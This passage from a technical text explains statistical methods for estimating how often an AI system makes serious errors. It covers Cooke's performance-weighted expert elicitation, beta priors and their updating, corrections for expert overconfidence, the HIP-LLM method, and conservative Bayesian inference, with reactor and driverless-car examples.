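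A separate information score is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst chooses a background range that includes every expert's answers and spreads probability evenly over it, often on a logarithmic scale. If rᵢ is the share of that probability in bin i, the expert's information on a question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the score is the average over all the questions. For example, if the background range is 0.1 to 1,000 errors per 100,000 conversations on a logarithmic scale, an expert with a median of about 3 and a 90% range of 1 to 10 scores 0.96. With the same median and a 90% range of 0.3 to 30, the expert would score 0.38.

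An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

or is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose the experts in the table have information scores of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, so that the least accurate is also the most confident. Without a cutoff, their weights are 84%, 15% and less than 1%. Calibration dominates because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less.

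With the cutoff, an expert who answers many questions maximizes her expected weight by stating what she really believes. The theory does not determine the cutoff's value, so the analyst picks the one that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the calibration questions. This often excludes most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. On the AI panel, the person who handled complaints could receive no weight because of her answers to ten other questions.

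### How well performance weights have worked

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so weighting the experts could improve the pooled answers considerably. The table gives average scores for the pooled distributions. "Same questions" means the analysts scored the pool on the questions they had used to set the weights.

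| | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, same questions | 0.31 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Information, same questions | 0.60 | 1.26 to 1.31 |
| Calibration, held-out questions | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Nane and Cooke's results for the same questions overstate the advantage of performance weights because the analysts chose the cutoff to maximise the score. For a fairer comparison, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the questions and scored the pool on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weights.

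That advantage came from narrower distributions, since calibration on the held-out questions was slightly worse. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss modest, because even a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5 on calibration. But a study with ten questions holds out only two for each test, which is too few to reveal much overconfidence. A release decision depends mainly on how high the failure rate might be, and a better combined score is weak evidence that the upper end of a narrower distribution is right.

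The weights can also be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and each split of the questions used 13 to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across splits. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their results support the method, but not any particular set of weights. An analyst can check for instability by leaving out one question or one expert at a time and recalculating the weights.

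Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, calculated the panel's average calibration score, and repeated this a thousand times. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better calibrated than others. This doesn't refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues treat it as a refutation, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure the difference well. Cooke and Goossens also accept that no theorem guarantees that performance weights will do better.

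### Does skill on calibration questions carry over?

Cooke co-wrote most of this validation work, although the data are public. Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments can show whether unequal weights are useful. According to Rae and Alexander's summary of the dispute, Bolger and Rowe think success on calibration questions depends largely on skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about the subject but gives suitably wide ranges may outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason why the less knowledgeable person should also do better on the questions that matter.

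Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration rather than closeness to the truth, and that there is no reason to doubt that good calibration would carry over. His side also complained, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that the critics had not used the public data on experts' performance.

The shuffling test shows that calibration persists from one question to another within a study, which supports Cooke on that point. But the analyst could find the answers to all those questions, so the test can't show whether the same experts would be well calibrated about failures too rare for anyone to count. For more common AI failures, a company could run something close to the experiment that Bolger and Rowe want. Before a release, it could set weights from calibration questions and record the predictions of both the weighted pool and the equally weighted pool, then compare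 them with the failure rate observed in use. It would need to repeat this over many releases, since one result could easily be luck.

### Calibration questions for AI failure rates

Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions, which would be easy to write, does not predict performance in an expert's own field. To check whether calibration questions are relevant enough, they suggest asking whether an expert who was badly wrong on them should have as much influence as one who was accurate. If the answer is yes, the questions are not relevant enough.

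The ground-beef question is a good model because it asks for the number of failures in a known number of samples. An AI version might be:

*Reviewers read 40,000 randomly chosen conversations from the first month of version 3. In how many did they find a serious error, as the test plan defines it?*

Developers on the panel may already know the answer, so the analyst also needs unpublished results from other products, or counts that reviewers have not finished. The most useful questions would probably give experts an earlier system's test results and ask for its failure rate in use, because they will have to make the same judgment about the new system.

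The analyst should draw the calibration questions from different releases, products and kinds of failure, because the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions were all about one release, and its users wrote harder prompts than the testers did, an expert who missed this could get all ten wrong for the same reason.

Calibration questions about sufficiently rare failures are harder to find. If a failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read a million to find about ten. Most questions will therefore concern rates nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and an expert who is well calibrated at those rates may not be at 1 in a million. Software can count some rare events, such as crashes and filter outages, but these may have little in common with dangerous advice. Without relevant questions, giving all experts equal weight is easier to defend.

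### Treating an estimate as data

No weighted average can correct an error that all the experts share. A different approach, which *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls supra-Bayesian, treats an expert's estimate like a reading from an imperfect instrument. The analyst starts with a prior for the failure probability p and specifies how likely the expert would be to give the estimate x for each possible value of p. Bayes' theorem then gives

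posterior for p ∝ prior for p × probability that the expert says x, given p

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, used this approach to estimate how often reactor cores melt. They first derived a distribution from operating experience, including near misses. They then treated the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as an expert's opinion and used it to update that distribution. They took account of critics' views of the study when modeling how far to trust it, so the criticism affected the final estimate.

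As a simplified example of such a model's effect, suppose the record of earlier versions suggests that the AI system fails once in 1,000 conversations, give or take a factor of three, and a developer estimates once in 100,000. In the table, errors in the estimates are assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| What the analyst believes about the developer's estimates | Centre of the posterior |
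|---|---|
| Unbiased, with a typical error of a factor of three | 1 in 10,000 |
| Usually ten times too low, with a typical further error of a factor of three | 1 in 3,200 |
| Usually ten times too low, with a typical further error of a factor of ten | 1 in 1,500 |

If the developer is unbiased and as reliable as the record, the result is the geometric mean, 1 in 10,000. This is an odd compromise, because it would mean that the record and the developer were both wrong by much more than usual. Under a bell curve, very large errors are almost impossible, but Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make them quite often. Commenting on that paper, Bordley points out that the combined distribution can have several peaks if the error model allows for very large errors. In the unbiased case, replacing both bell curves with Cauchy distributions,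 which have much fatter tails, gives peaks near 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 76,000. The two peaks are a sign that one of the sources is probably badly wrong, and that it would be worth finding out which.

The error model also has to allow for experts who make the same mistakes. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 large panels and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39, measured by where the true answers fell in each expert's distributions. If the errors in their estimates had this correlation, five experts would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide no more than 2.6 independent experts would.

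Cooke and Goossens object that the analyst needs a joint distribution for the quantities of interest, the calibration answers and everything the experts might say about them, and that a group of decision-makers has no single prior to start from. The choice of error model can also greatly change the answer, as the table shows. Calibration questions can help with this choice too. If a developer's estimates for ten earlier releases were typically three times too low, the analyst has some evidence for tripling the next one. Without such a record, the analyst should show the result under several error models, including one that a critic of the system would accept.

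## Turning judgments into a prior and updating it

Suppose the panel settles on a median of 23 serious errors per 100,000 conversations for the AI system, and a 95th percentile of 192. Bayes' theorem needs a probability for every possible failure rate, so the analyst has to fit a curve to these two numbers. The usual choice for a failure probability p is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

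p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The beta distribution's mean is a/(a + b). When failures are rare, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median depends almost entirely on a, so the analyst can use the elicited ratio to look up a in a table like this one and then choose b to match the elicited median.

| a | 95th percentile divided by median |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 |

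The panel's ratio is about 8.4, so a is 0.5, and setting b to 1,000 matches the panel's 95th percentile. If the experts give more than two quantiles, usually no beta distribution matches them all, and a computer finds the closest one.

The analyst should then show the experts a percentile of the curve that they did not specify. For example, the 5th percentile of Beta(0.5, 1000) is 2 errors per million. If the experts think a rate that low is absurd, the curve does not describe their opinion, even though it matches both of their answers.

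Published priors are often less well justified than this. Botts found no consistent way of choosing a and b in reliability studies, and cites three studies whose priors had average success rates of 75%, 90% and 98%.

### The beta update

If a test produces f failures and s successes, the likelihood is proportional to p^f × (1 − p)^s. Multiplying this by the prior only adds to the exponents, so

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + f, b + s)

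A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior therefore acts like an earlier test with *a* failures and *b* successes. Beta(0.5, 1000) counts for about as much as half a failure in 1,000 conversations.

The Beta(0.5, 1000) prior has a 95th percentile of about 19 in 10,000. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the distribution becomes Beta(0.5, 4000), with a 95th percentile of 4.8 in 10,000. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, it becomes Beta(1.5, 3999), with a 95th percentile of 9.8 in 10,000. The table compares this prior with a uniform prior and with Beta(0.5, 10000), which is more concentrated near zero.

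| Prior | 95th percentile before testing, per 100,000 | After 3,000 clean tests | After one failure in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95,000 | 100 | 158 |
| Beta(0.5, 1000) | 192 | 48 | 98 |
| Beta(0.5, 10000) | 19 | 15 | 30 |

With the confident prior, the clean tests lower the 95th percentile only from 1.9 to 1.5 in 10,000, so nearly all of the answer comes from the experts. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% probability while keeping a at 0.5, an assessor needs a b of about 16,200. That prior has a 95th percentile of 1.2 in 10,000 before anyone runs a test.

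Sensitivity analysis compares the results under several reasonable priors. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, a guide for American defence testers, recommend it for any analysis that uses a prior. It is most useful for checking whether the choice of prior changes the decision. If the company will release the system only when the 95th percentile is below 1 in 2,000, the system qualifies under both of the experts' priors. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, it qualifies only under the confident prior, and the company would be relying on the evidence for that prior rather than on the tests.

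Estimates built from a fault tree need more care, because the product of several beta distributions is not a beta distribution. In a simple method described by Botts, a computer repeatedly draws a failure probability for each part, combines them into a probability for the whole system, and simulates the whole-system test. It keeps a draw only if the simulated test produced the same number of failures as the real one. The draws it keeps are a sample from the posterior.

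Priors that look weak for each part can also imply a strong prior for the whole system. If a system works only if all three of its parts work, and each part's reliability has a uniform prior, the system's expected reliability is 1 in 8. With ten parts, it is about 1 in 1,000. Wilson and Fronczyk warn that this pessimism grows with the number of parts, and they consider finding good priors for such systems an open research problem.

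### How much the shape matters

Distributions other than the beta can also fit the experts' two answers. Nuclear engineers have often used the log-normal, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table gives failure rates per 100,000 conversations for Beta(0.5, 1000) and for a log-normal prior with the same median and 95th percentile.

| | Beta | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile before testing | 0.2 | 2.7 |
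| Median before testing | 23 | 23 |
| 95th percentile before testing | 192 | 192 |
| 99.9th percentile before testing | 540 | 1,250 |
| Median after 3,000 clean tests | 6 | 11 |
| 95th percentile after 3,000 clean tests | 48 | 48 |
| 99.9th percentile after 3,000 clean tests | 135 | 128 |

Before testing, the log-normal prior gives a probability of about 1 in 570 that the system fails in more than 1% of conversations, while the beta prior gives less than 1 in 100,000. The tests found no failures, which removes this difference, because a system with such a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. The tests provide much less information about how low the failure rate is, and the two posterior medians still differ by a factor of two.

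The upper tail remains a problem when the prior is so strong that the tests add little. Suppose we shift both priors to failure rates ten times lower. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the log-normal gives a probability of about 1 in 24,000 that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, while the beta gives about 1 in 3 million. No expert could say which is right, so an assessor should not quote either.

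### When the tests disagree with the prior

A prior also predicts how the test will turn out, and the analyst can check the prediction. When failures are rare, a Beta(a, b) prior gives n clean tests a probability of about

(b / (b + n))^a

The probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is 50% under Beta(0.5, 1000) and 88% under Beta(0.5, 10000). Under Beta(0.5, 10000), the probability of three or more failures is only 0.4%, so if three occurred, either the prior or the test would probably be wrong. A result with no failures would conflict with the uniform prior, which gives it a probability of 1 in 3,001. This is another reason not to treat the uniform prior as neutral.

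It is worth showing the experts these predictions before the tests begin. An expert who is comfortable with a 95th percentile of 19 per 100,000 may be less comfortable knowing that the same prior implies only a 12% chance of any failure in 3,000 conversations.

However, the check is weak at detecting overoptimistic experts, which is the error that matters most. A failure rate of one in 5,000 conversations is about nine times the median of the confident prior, yet a system with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests 55% of the time.

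If ten of the 3,000 tests fail, a rate of 333 per 100,000, the Beta(0.5, 10000) prior becomes Beta(10.5, 12990). This posterior has a mean of 81 per 100,000 and gives less than a 5% probability to a rate above 130. It is a poor estimate because neither the experts' judgments nor the test results support a rate near 81. A log-normal prior with the same median and 95th percentile has a longer tail, so the test data shift it more, and its posterior mean is about 240.

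Mixing priors offers similar protection. If the analyst gives 99% of the weight to Beta(0.5, 10000) and 1% to Beta(0.5, 1000), Bayes' theorem multiplies each weight by the probability of the test results under that prior. After ten failures, Beta(0.5, 1000) has over 99% of the weight, and the estimate rises to about 260 per 100,000. A prior that gives high failure rates zero probability can never recover in this way because, as Wilson and Fronczyk point out, a value with zero probability in the prior has zero probability in the posterior, whatever the data.

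When the test results conflict with the prior, the analyst should look for the cause before changing the prior. The grader may have marked acceptable responses as failures, the test conversations may have been harder than real ones, or the experts may have had a narrower kind of error in mind. Quietly replacing the prior with one that fits the results would count those results twice.

### Correcting for overconfidence

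Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so a prior fitted to them will be too narrow as well. Suppose that experts' 90% ranges contain the true value only 36% of the time, as one comparison of engineers' estimates with later data found. If their errors follow a normal distribution and their best estimates are unbiased, the prior should be about 3.5 times as wide as their ranges imply. This is the ratio 1.645/0.468, because a range containing 90% of the probability extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, while one containing 36% extends only 0.468.

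For failure rates, the widening applies to the logarithm of the rate. For example, an expert might give a median of 10 errors per 100,000 and a 90% range of 3.3 to 30, which is a factor of three either way. Widening that range 3.5 times raises the factor to about 47 (3^3.5), so the range becomes 0.2 to 470.

| | Stated prior | Widened prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile before testing, per 100,000 | 30 | 475 |
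| Mean before testing | 12.5 | 157 |
| 95th percentile after 3,000 clean tests | 24 | 33 |
| Median after 3,000 clean tests | 9 | 3 |

Before testing, widening the prior multiplies the expected failure rate by more than twelve. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it raises the 95th percentile only from 24 to 33, because the tests have ruled out most of the high rates that widening added. It also lowers the median, because it makes very low failure rates more probable and the tests cannot rule those out. An analyst who suspects that experts are too optimistic as well as overconfident should therefore both raise the centre of the prior and widen it.

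The multiplier is uncertain. If four of an expert's ten calibration answers fell inside the 90% ranges, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the multiplier from 1.5 to 11. The multiplier also depends on how the analyst asked the question. *The "Best" Approach To Converting Extrema and Percentiles From Expert Opinion* (2011), a presentation to cost estimators, reports that people who receive no feedback give a minimum and maximum near their 20th and 80th percentiles. Treating the answers as those percentiles would roughly double the spread.

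*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposed a Bayesian model to make such corrections. In comments that appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron describes overconfidence as a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, and he thinks changing how people are questioned may help a lot more. An analyst can use both remedies, but after improving the questions, they can't keep using a multiplier measured with the old ones.

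### The dispute over widening reactor data

Nuclear engineers argued about this correction in the 1980s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had published distributions of failure rates for reactor components, based partly on experts' estimates. Analysts widened these distributions in several later risk assessments to allow for the experts' overconfidence. *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984) describes the popular method, which was to treat the published 90% ranges as 60% ranges, increasing the probability in each tail from 5% to 20%.

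Martz thought the popular method was generally much too conservative. He proposed estimating the spread between experts from their estimates, using a statistical model that included two sources of variation and allowed for bias. In one case, the popular method produced a distribution more than a hundred times broader than his. In another, the most he could justify was increasing the probability in each tail from 5% to 12%.

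The choice between 20% and 12% tails can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose a component's published range extends a factor of ten either side of the median. Moving to 20% tails, as in the popular method, widens this to a factor of 90, while moving to 12%, Martz's limit, widens it to a factor of 25. If the distribution is log-normal and the median stays the same, the mean failure rate rises 16-fold with the popular method and about 2.6-fold with Martz's limit. A risk assessment that adds up mean failure rates could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which components to improve, depending on the method used.

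Apostolakis (1985) responded with a comment, *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?*, and Martz replied in the same issue. The two had already disagreed in 1979 over Apostolakis and Mosleh's use of expert opinion to update an estimate of how often reactor cores melt. Martz called that a misapplication of Bayesian methods. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) answered in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* that evidence does not have to be statistical, and that new evidence about rare events will almost always be expert opinion.

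The right tail size depends on how good the experts are, which is the question in Apostolakis's subtitle, and only later data can answer it. If the experts' 90% ranges contain 60% of the true failure rates, each tail should hold 20% of the probability, and if they contain 76%, each should hold 12%. If they contain only 36%, each tail should hold 32%, and even the popular method was not cautious enough. A statistical model of how experts differ from one another can't settle this, because experts who all make the same mistake will agree closely.

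### Learning a prior from earlier versions

A company can base the prior on its record of earlier releases. Suppose reviewers have measured the serious error rate of several releases of the AI system, and the rates average 30 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 30 per 100,000. A beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is about Beta(1, 3300). If 3,000 tests of the new release produce no serious errors, the 95th percentile of the updated distribution is 47 per 100,000.

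If the releases had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the prior would be about Beta(9, 30000), and the same clean tests would lower the mean only from 30 to 27. This is reasonable because when every past release has failed at about the same rate, one clean run is more likely to be luck than a sign of a much better system.

The analyst has to separate real differences between releases from chance. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations from each release and the true rate was always 30 per 100,000, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 17 per 100,000. An observed standard deviation of 20 would then imply that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 10, since 20² − 17² is roughly 10².

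Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes when they estimate a and b from the data and then treat them as known. A full hierarchical model gives a and b a prior distribution, so the result includes the uncertainty about them, which is large with only four or five releases. RADS, a reliability program from the American nuclear laboratory INL, uses empirical Bayes to fit a distribution to data from many plants and estimate each plant's failure probability. It then widens the intervals somewhat to allow for error in a and b.

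All of these models assume that nobody could have said beforehand which of the releases, old or new, would be better. A small update may satisfy this assumption, but a release with a new training method or the ability to use tools may not. A steady trend also breaks the assumption. If the failure rate has halved with every release, the company should not expect the next release's rate to return to the average.

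One remedy is to discount old evidence. Wilson and Fronczyk illustrate this with invented data for a guided bomb that failed in 3 of 17 earlier tests. They count those tests as only 7 when combining them with 14 new ones, because the earlier tests were only partly realistic. The AI system's previous version had 12 serious errors in 400,000 conversations. At full weight, those conversations would overwhelm 3,000 new tests. The table shows how the discount affects the estimate for the new version, given a uniform prior and 3,000 clean new tests.

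| Weight given to the previous version | Old evidence counted | 95th percentile, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 failures in 400,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.2 failures in 40,000 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.12 failures in 4,000 | 46 |
| 0% | None | 100 |

The weight changes the answer by a factor of 20, and there is no formula for choosing it. More complex models can estimate the weight from the data, but 3,000 clean tests contain little information about whether the new version resembles the old one. The company's record of past updates is a better guide. If the failure rate changed by a factor of five or more in two of the last ten updates, full weight is indefensible, even if the developers say the present update is small.

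Discounting also assumes that the old rate is still the best guess and that only the confidence in it should fall. If an update to the system adds a new kind of failure, it is better to give that kind its own prior and tests.

### Ranges of priors for language models

An analyst who can't defend a single prior can use a set of priors and report the highest and lowest results. This approach is called imprecise probability. Suppose the experts will say only that a is between 0.5 and 1 and b is between 1,000 and 10,000. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95th percentile of the failure rate is between 15 and 75 per 100,000, depending on the prior.

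Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built their 2025 method for language models, HIP-LLM, on this idea. It combines ranges of priors with a hierarchical model in which kinds of task within a domain, such as two kinds of coding, share information, while separate domains do not. For each kind of task, the probability of success θ has the prior

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

Here μ is the average success rate in the domain, and ν describes how closely the success rates for different kinds of task cluster around it. Both are unknown, so μ has a beta prior with parameters A and B, and ν has a gamma prior with parameters C and D and a mean of C/D. The assessor gives a range for each of the four parameters. A computer then calculates the posterior for many combinations of values from these ranges, weights the kinds of task by their share of use, and reports the lowest and highest results.

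In a worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor thinks a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. The researchers translate this opinion into ranges of 8 to 18 for A, 2 to 4 for B, and 3 to 10 for C, with D fixed at 0.1. But these ranges allow A = 8 with B = 4, which gives an average of 67%, well below the assessor's minimum of 80%. An analyst should check every combination of the ranges' endpoints, or define the ranges directly in terms of the average and the confidence.

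The experiments used four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, on two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. A computer tried 160 combinations of the four parameters in each domain. Changing A or B mainly moved the estimates up or down, while changing C or D mainly changed the distance between the limits. The models' expected chance of succeeding on the next task was about 80% to 87%. At those rates, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 11% to 25%.

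To compare the method with others, the researchers simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6%. The table gives the results for 1,900 simulated tests when each method was given the correct operational profile. HiBayES is an earlier hierarchical method that uses uninformative priors.

| Method | Error in the median, percentage points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate beta priors, uniform | 0.8 | 54.9% to 60.6% |
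| Separate beta priors, centred on the true values | 0.6 | 55.4% to 60.4% |
| HiBayES | 1.1 | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 0.4 to 1.2 | 54.5% to 61.0% |

HIP-LLM was not clearly more accurate than the uniform beta prior, which takes one line of arithmetic. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how much the answer depends on the prior, which was not much in this case. The results for ten times as many tests contain an error. With the correct profile, HIP-LLM's medians run from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its 90% interval starts at 58.3%. A median can't lie outside its distribution's 90% interval, so these figures can't support a conclusion about accuracy.

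In another experiment, the researchers studied what happens when a model remembers earlier questions. They asked 300 reading questions in one session, then represented the effect of memory by raising the success rate from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%. The estimates moved smoothly, as they should. But this doesn't test the more serious effect of dependence, which is that related answers provide less information than independent ones.

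In all of these experiments the systems failed often, so the data could correct a poor prior. With 3,000 tests without a failure and a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the limits would depend mostly on the assessor's ranges. In the earlier example, raising the maximum b from 10,000 to 100,000 reduces the lower limit from 15 per 100,000 to about 2 without any new tests. The upper limit of 75 per 100,000 is safer to report, but it too depends on the assessor having included a sufficiently pessimistic prior. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this weakness.

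## Bounds that need only part of a prior

An expert may be able to defend only one statement about a failure probability, such as "I am 95% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000". An analyst who fits a beta or log-normal curve to that statement adds many opinions that the expert never gave. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst instead writes down only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the result from the least favourable one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and researchers at City, University of London, developed most of it.

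### One belief, before any tests

In the simplest case, the assessor is sure with probability 1 − x that the failure probability p is at most y. The chance that the next conversation fails is then the mean of the prior, and we want to know how large that mean could be. The belief puts probability 1 − x somewhere between 0 and y, and the mean is largest if all of it is at y. The remaining x is somewhere between y and 1, and the mean is largest if all of that is at 1. So

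worst-case mean = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For an assessor who is 99% sure that p is below 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming 1 in a million with the same confidence would barely lower it. To guarantee a mean no higher than 1 in 1,000, an assessor must be 99.91% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000.

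Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason more loosely in real safety cases. An engineer who was 99% confident that a failure rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000 would treat it as certain to be no higher than 1 in 1,000, because that bound was a hundred times less strict. This overlooks how high the rate could be if the original claim is wrong, as an example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

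### Adding clean tests

The worst case above includes a 1% chance that the system fails every time, which a single successful test would rule out. After n clean tests, the doubtful probability x does the most damage at some lower value, q. If q is high, the system would probably have failed a test, so the clean run removes most of the doubt. If q is close to y, the doubt survives but makes little difference. Bishop and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior still has only two points, y and q. By Bayes' theorem, its mean after the tests is

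[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n × y + x(1 − q)^n × q] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − q)^n]

and the assessor chooses the q that makes this as large as possible. When x is small, q is about y + 1/n.

For the AI system, take x = 0.05, y = 1 in 10,000 and n = 3,000. Before the tests, the worst-case mean is about 0.05. The calculation after the tests has four steps:

1. The worst q is about 4.4 in 10,000.
2. A system at y passes all the tests with probability 0.741, so its weight is 0.95 × 0.741 = 0.704.
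3. A system at q passes with probability 0.267, so its weight is 0.05 × 0.267 = 0.0134.
4. The mean is (0.704 × 0.0001 + 0.0134 × 0.00044) / (0.704 + 0.0134), or about 1.1 in 10,000.

3,000 clean conversations reduce the worst-case mean by a factor of almost 500. For small x, this mean is close to y + x/((1 − x)en), where e is about 2.718. Only the second term shrinks as testing continues, so the assessor cannot claim a mean below y however many tests the system passes.

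The result therefore depends heavily on whether y was right, and much less on the confidence attached to it.

| Belief before testing | Worst-case mean before testing, per 10,000 | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 501 | 1.1 |
| 80% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 2,001 | 1.3 |
| 50% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 5,001 | 1.9 |
| 95% sure of 1 in 2,000 | 505 | 5.1 |
| 95% sure of 1 in 1,000 | 510 | 10.1 |

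If an assessor states 95% confidence when 80% was right, the answer is about a sixth too low. Stating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 makes it too low by a factor of nearly ten, and the tests give only weak protection against this larger mistake. A system that fails in 5 of every 10,000 conversations would pass all 3,000 tests 22% of the time, and the assessor would then report 1.1 failures per 10,000.

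An assessor who needs a claim below y has to state a second belief, such as a 30% chance that p is below 1 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues doubt that this will often work, because people are poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution.

### A different claim needs a different worst case

A regulator might ask how sure the assessor is that p is below some limit b, instead of asking for the mean. The least favourable prior then puts the doubtful probability just above b, where the system breaks the limit but is most likely to pass the tests. The assessor's confidence after n clean tests is at least

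(1 − x)(1 − y)^n / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − b)^n]

With the same beliefs and tests as before, we can be at least 99.6% confident that the AI system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and at least 98.4% confident that it meets a limit of 1 in 2,000. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, which equals y, the confidence stays at 95%.

No single prior is the worst case for every question, so reusing the earlier prior here would be a mistake. That prior put the assessor's doubt at a failure rate of 4.4 in 10,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so it would make the assessor 100% sure that the system meets the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

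Leaving out most of a prior can greatly increase the testing required. Littlewood and Wright calculated that an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only two facts about that prior, the probabilities that p is below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. A uniform prior puts very little probability on either range, so these two facts give the assessor little reason to expect a reliable system. The method reduces testing only when the stated beliefs are strong.

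### The driverless-car study

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the mileage question from *Driving to Safety*. They assumed that, before road testing, an assessor is 90% sure that a company has met its goal of making its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. They also assumed that no car could average fewer than one fatal accident per 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. They chose these beliefs as illustrations and did not elicit them from anyone.

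Solving the previous formula for n gives the number of clean miles needed:

n ≈ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × (x / (1 − x))] / (b − y)

Here c is the confidence the regulator wants, b is the human death rate and y is the company's goal.

| Belief that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
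| No prior (*Driving to Safety*) | 275 million |

Strong belief cuts the required miles by three-quarters. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs almost as many miles as the classical calculation requires, and a more sceptical one needs more.

The same formula applies to the AI system. An assessor may want to be 95% sure that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If they were 90% sure before testing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000, they need about 830 conversations without a failure, instead of 3,000. If they were only 10% sure of that, they need about 5,700.

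No amount of driving can support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In their example with 43 deaths, showing a rate 20% lower than the human one would take 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 3,600 years to cover 79 billion miles.

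Part of that increase is an artefact of the assumptions. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable prior has the 90% belief at the lowest rate allowed, one death in 10^15 miles, instead of at the company's goal. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it counts very heavily against the belief that the cars are safe. Each tenfold reduction in the assumed minimum adds about 210 million miles to the requirement after one death, and with a minimum of zero no number of miles would be enough. The assessor should therefore choose the minimum as carefully as the goal, even though the minimum has no effect until a death occurs.

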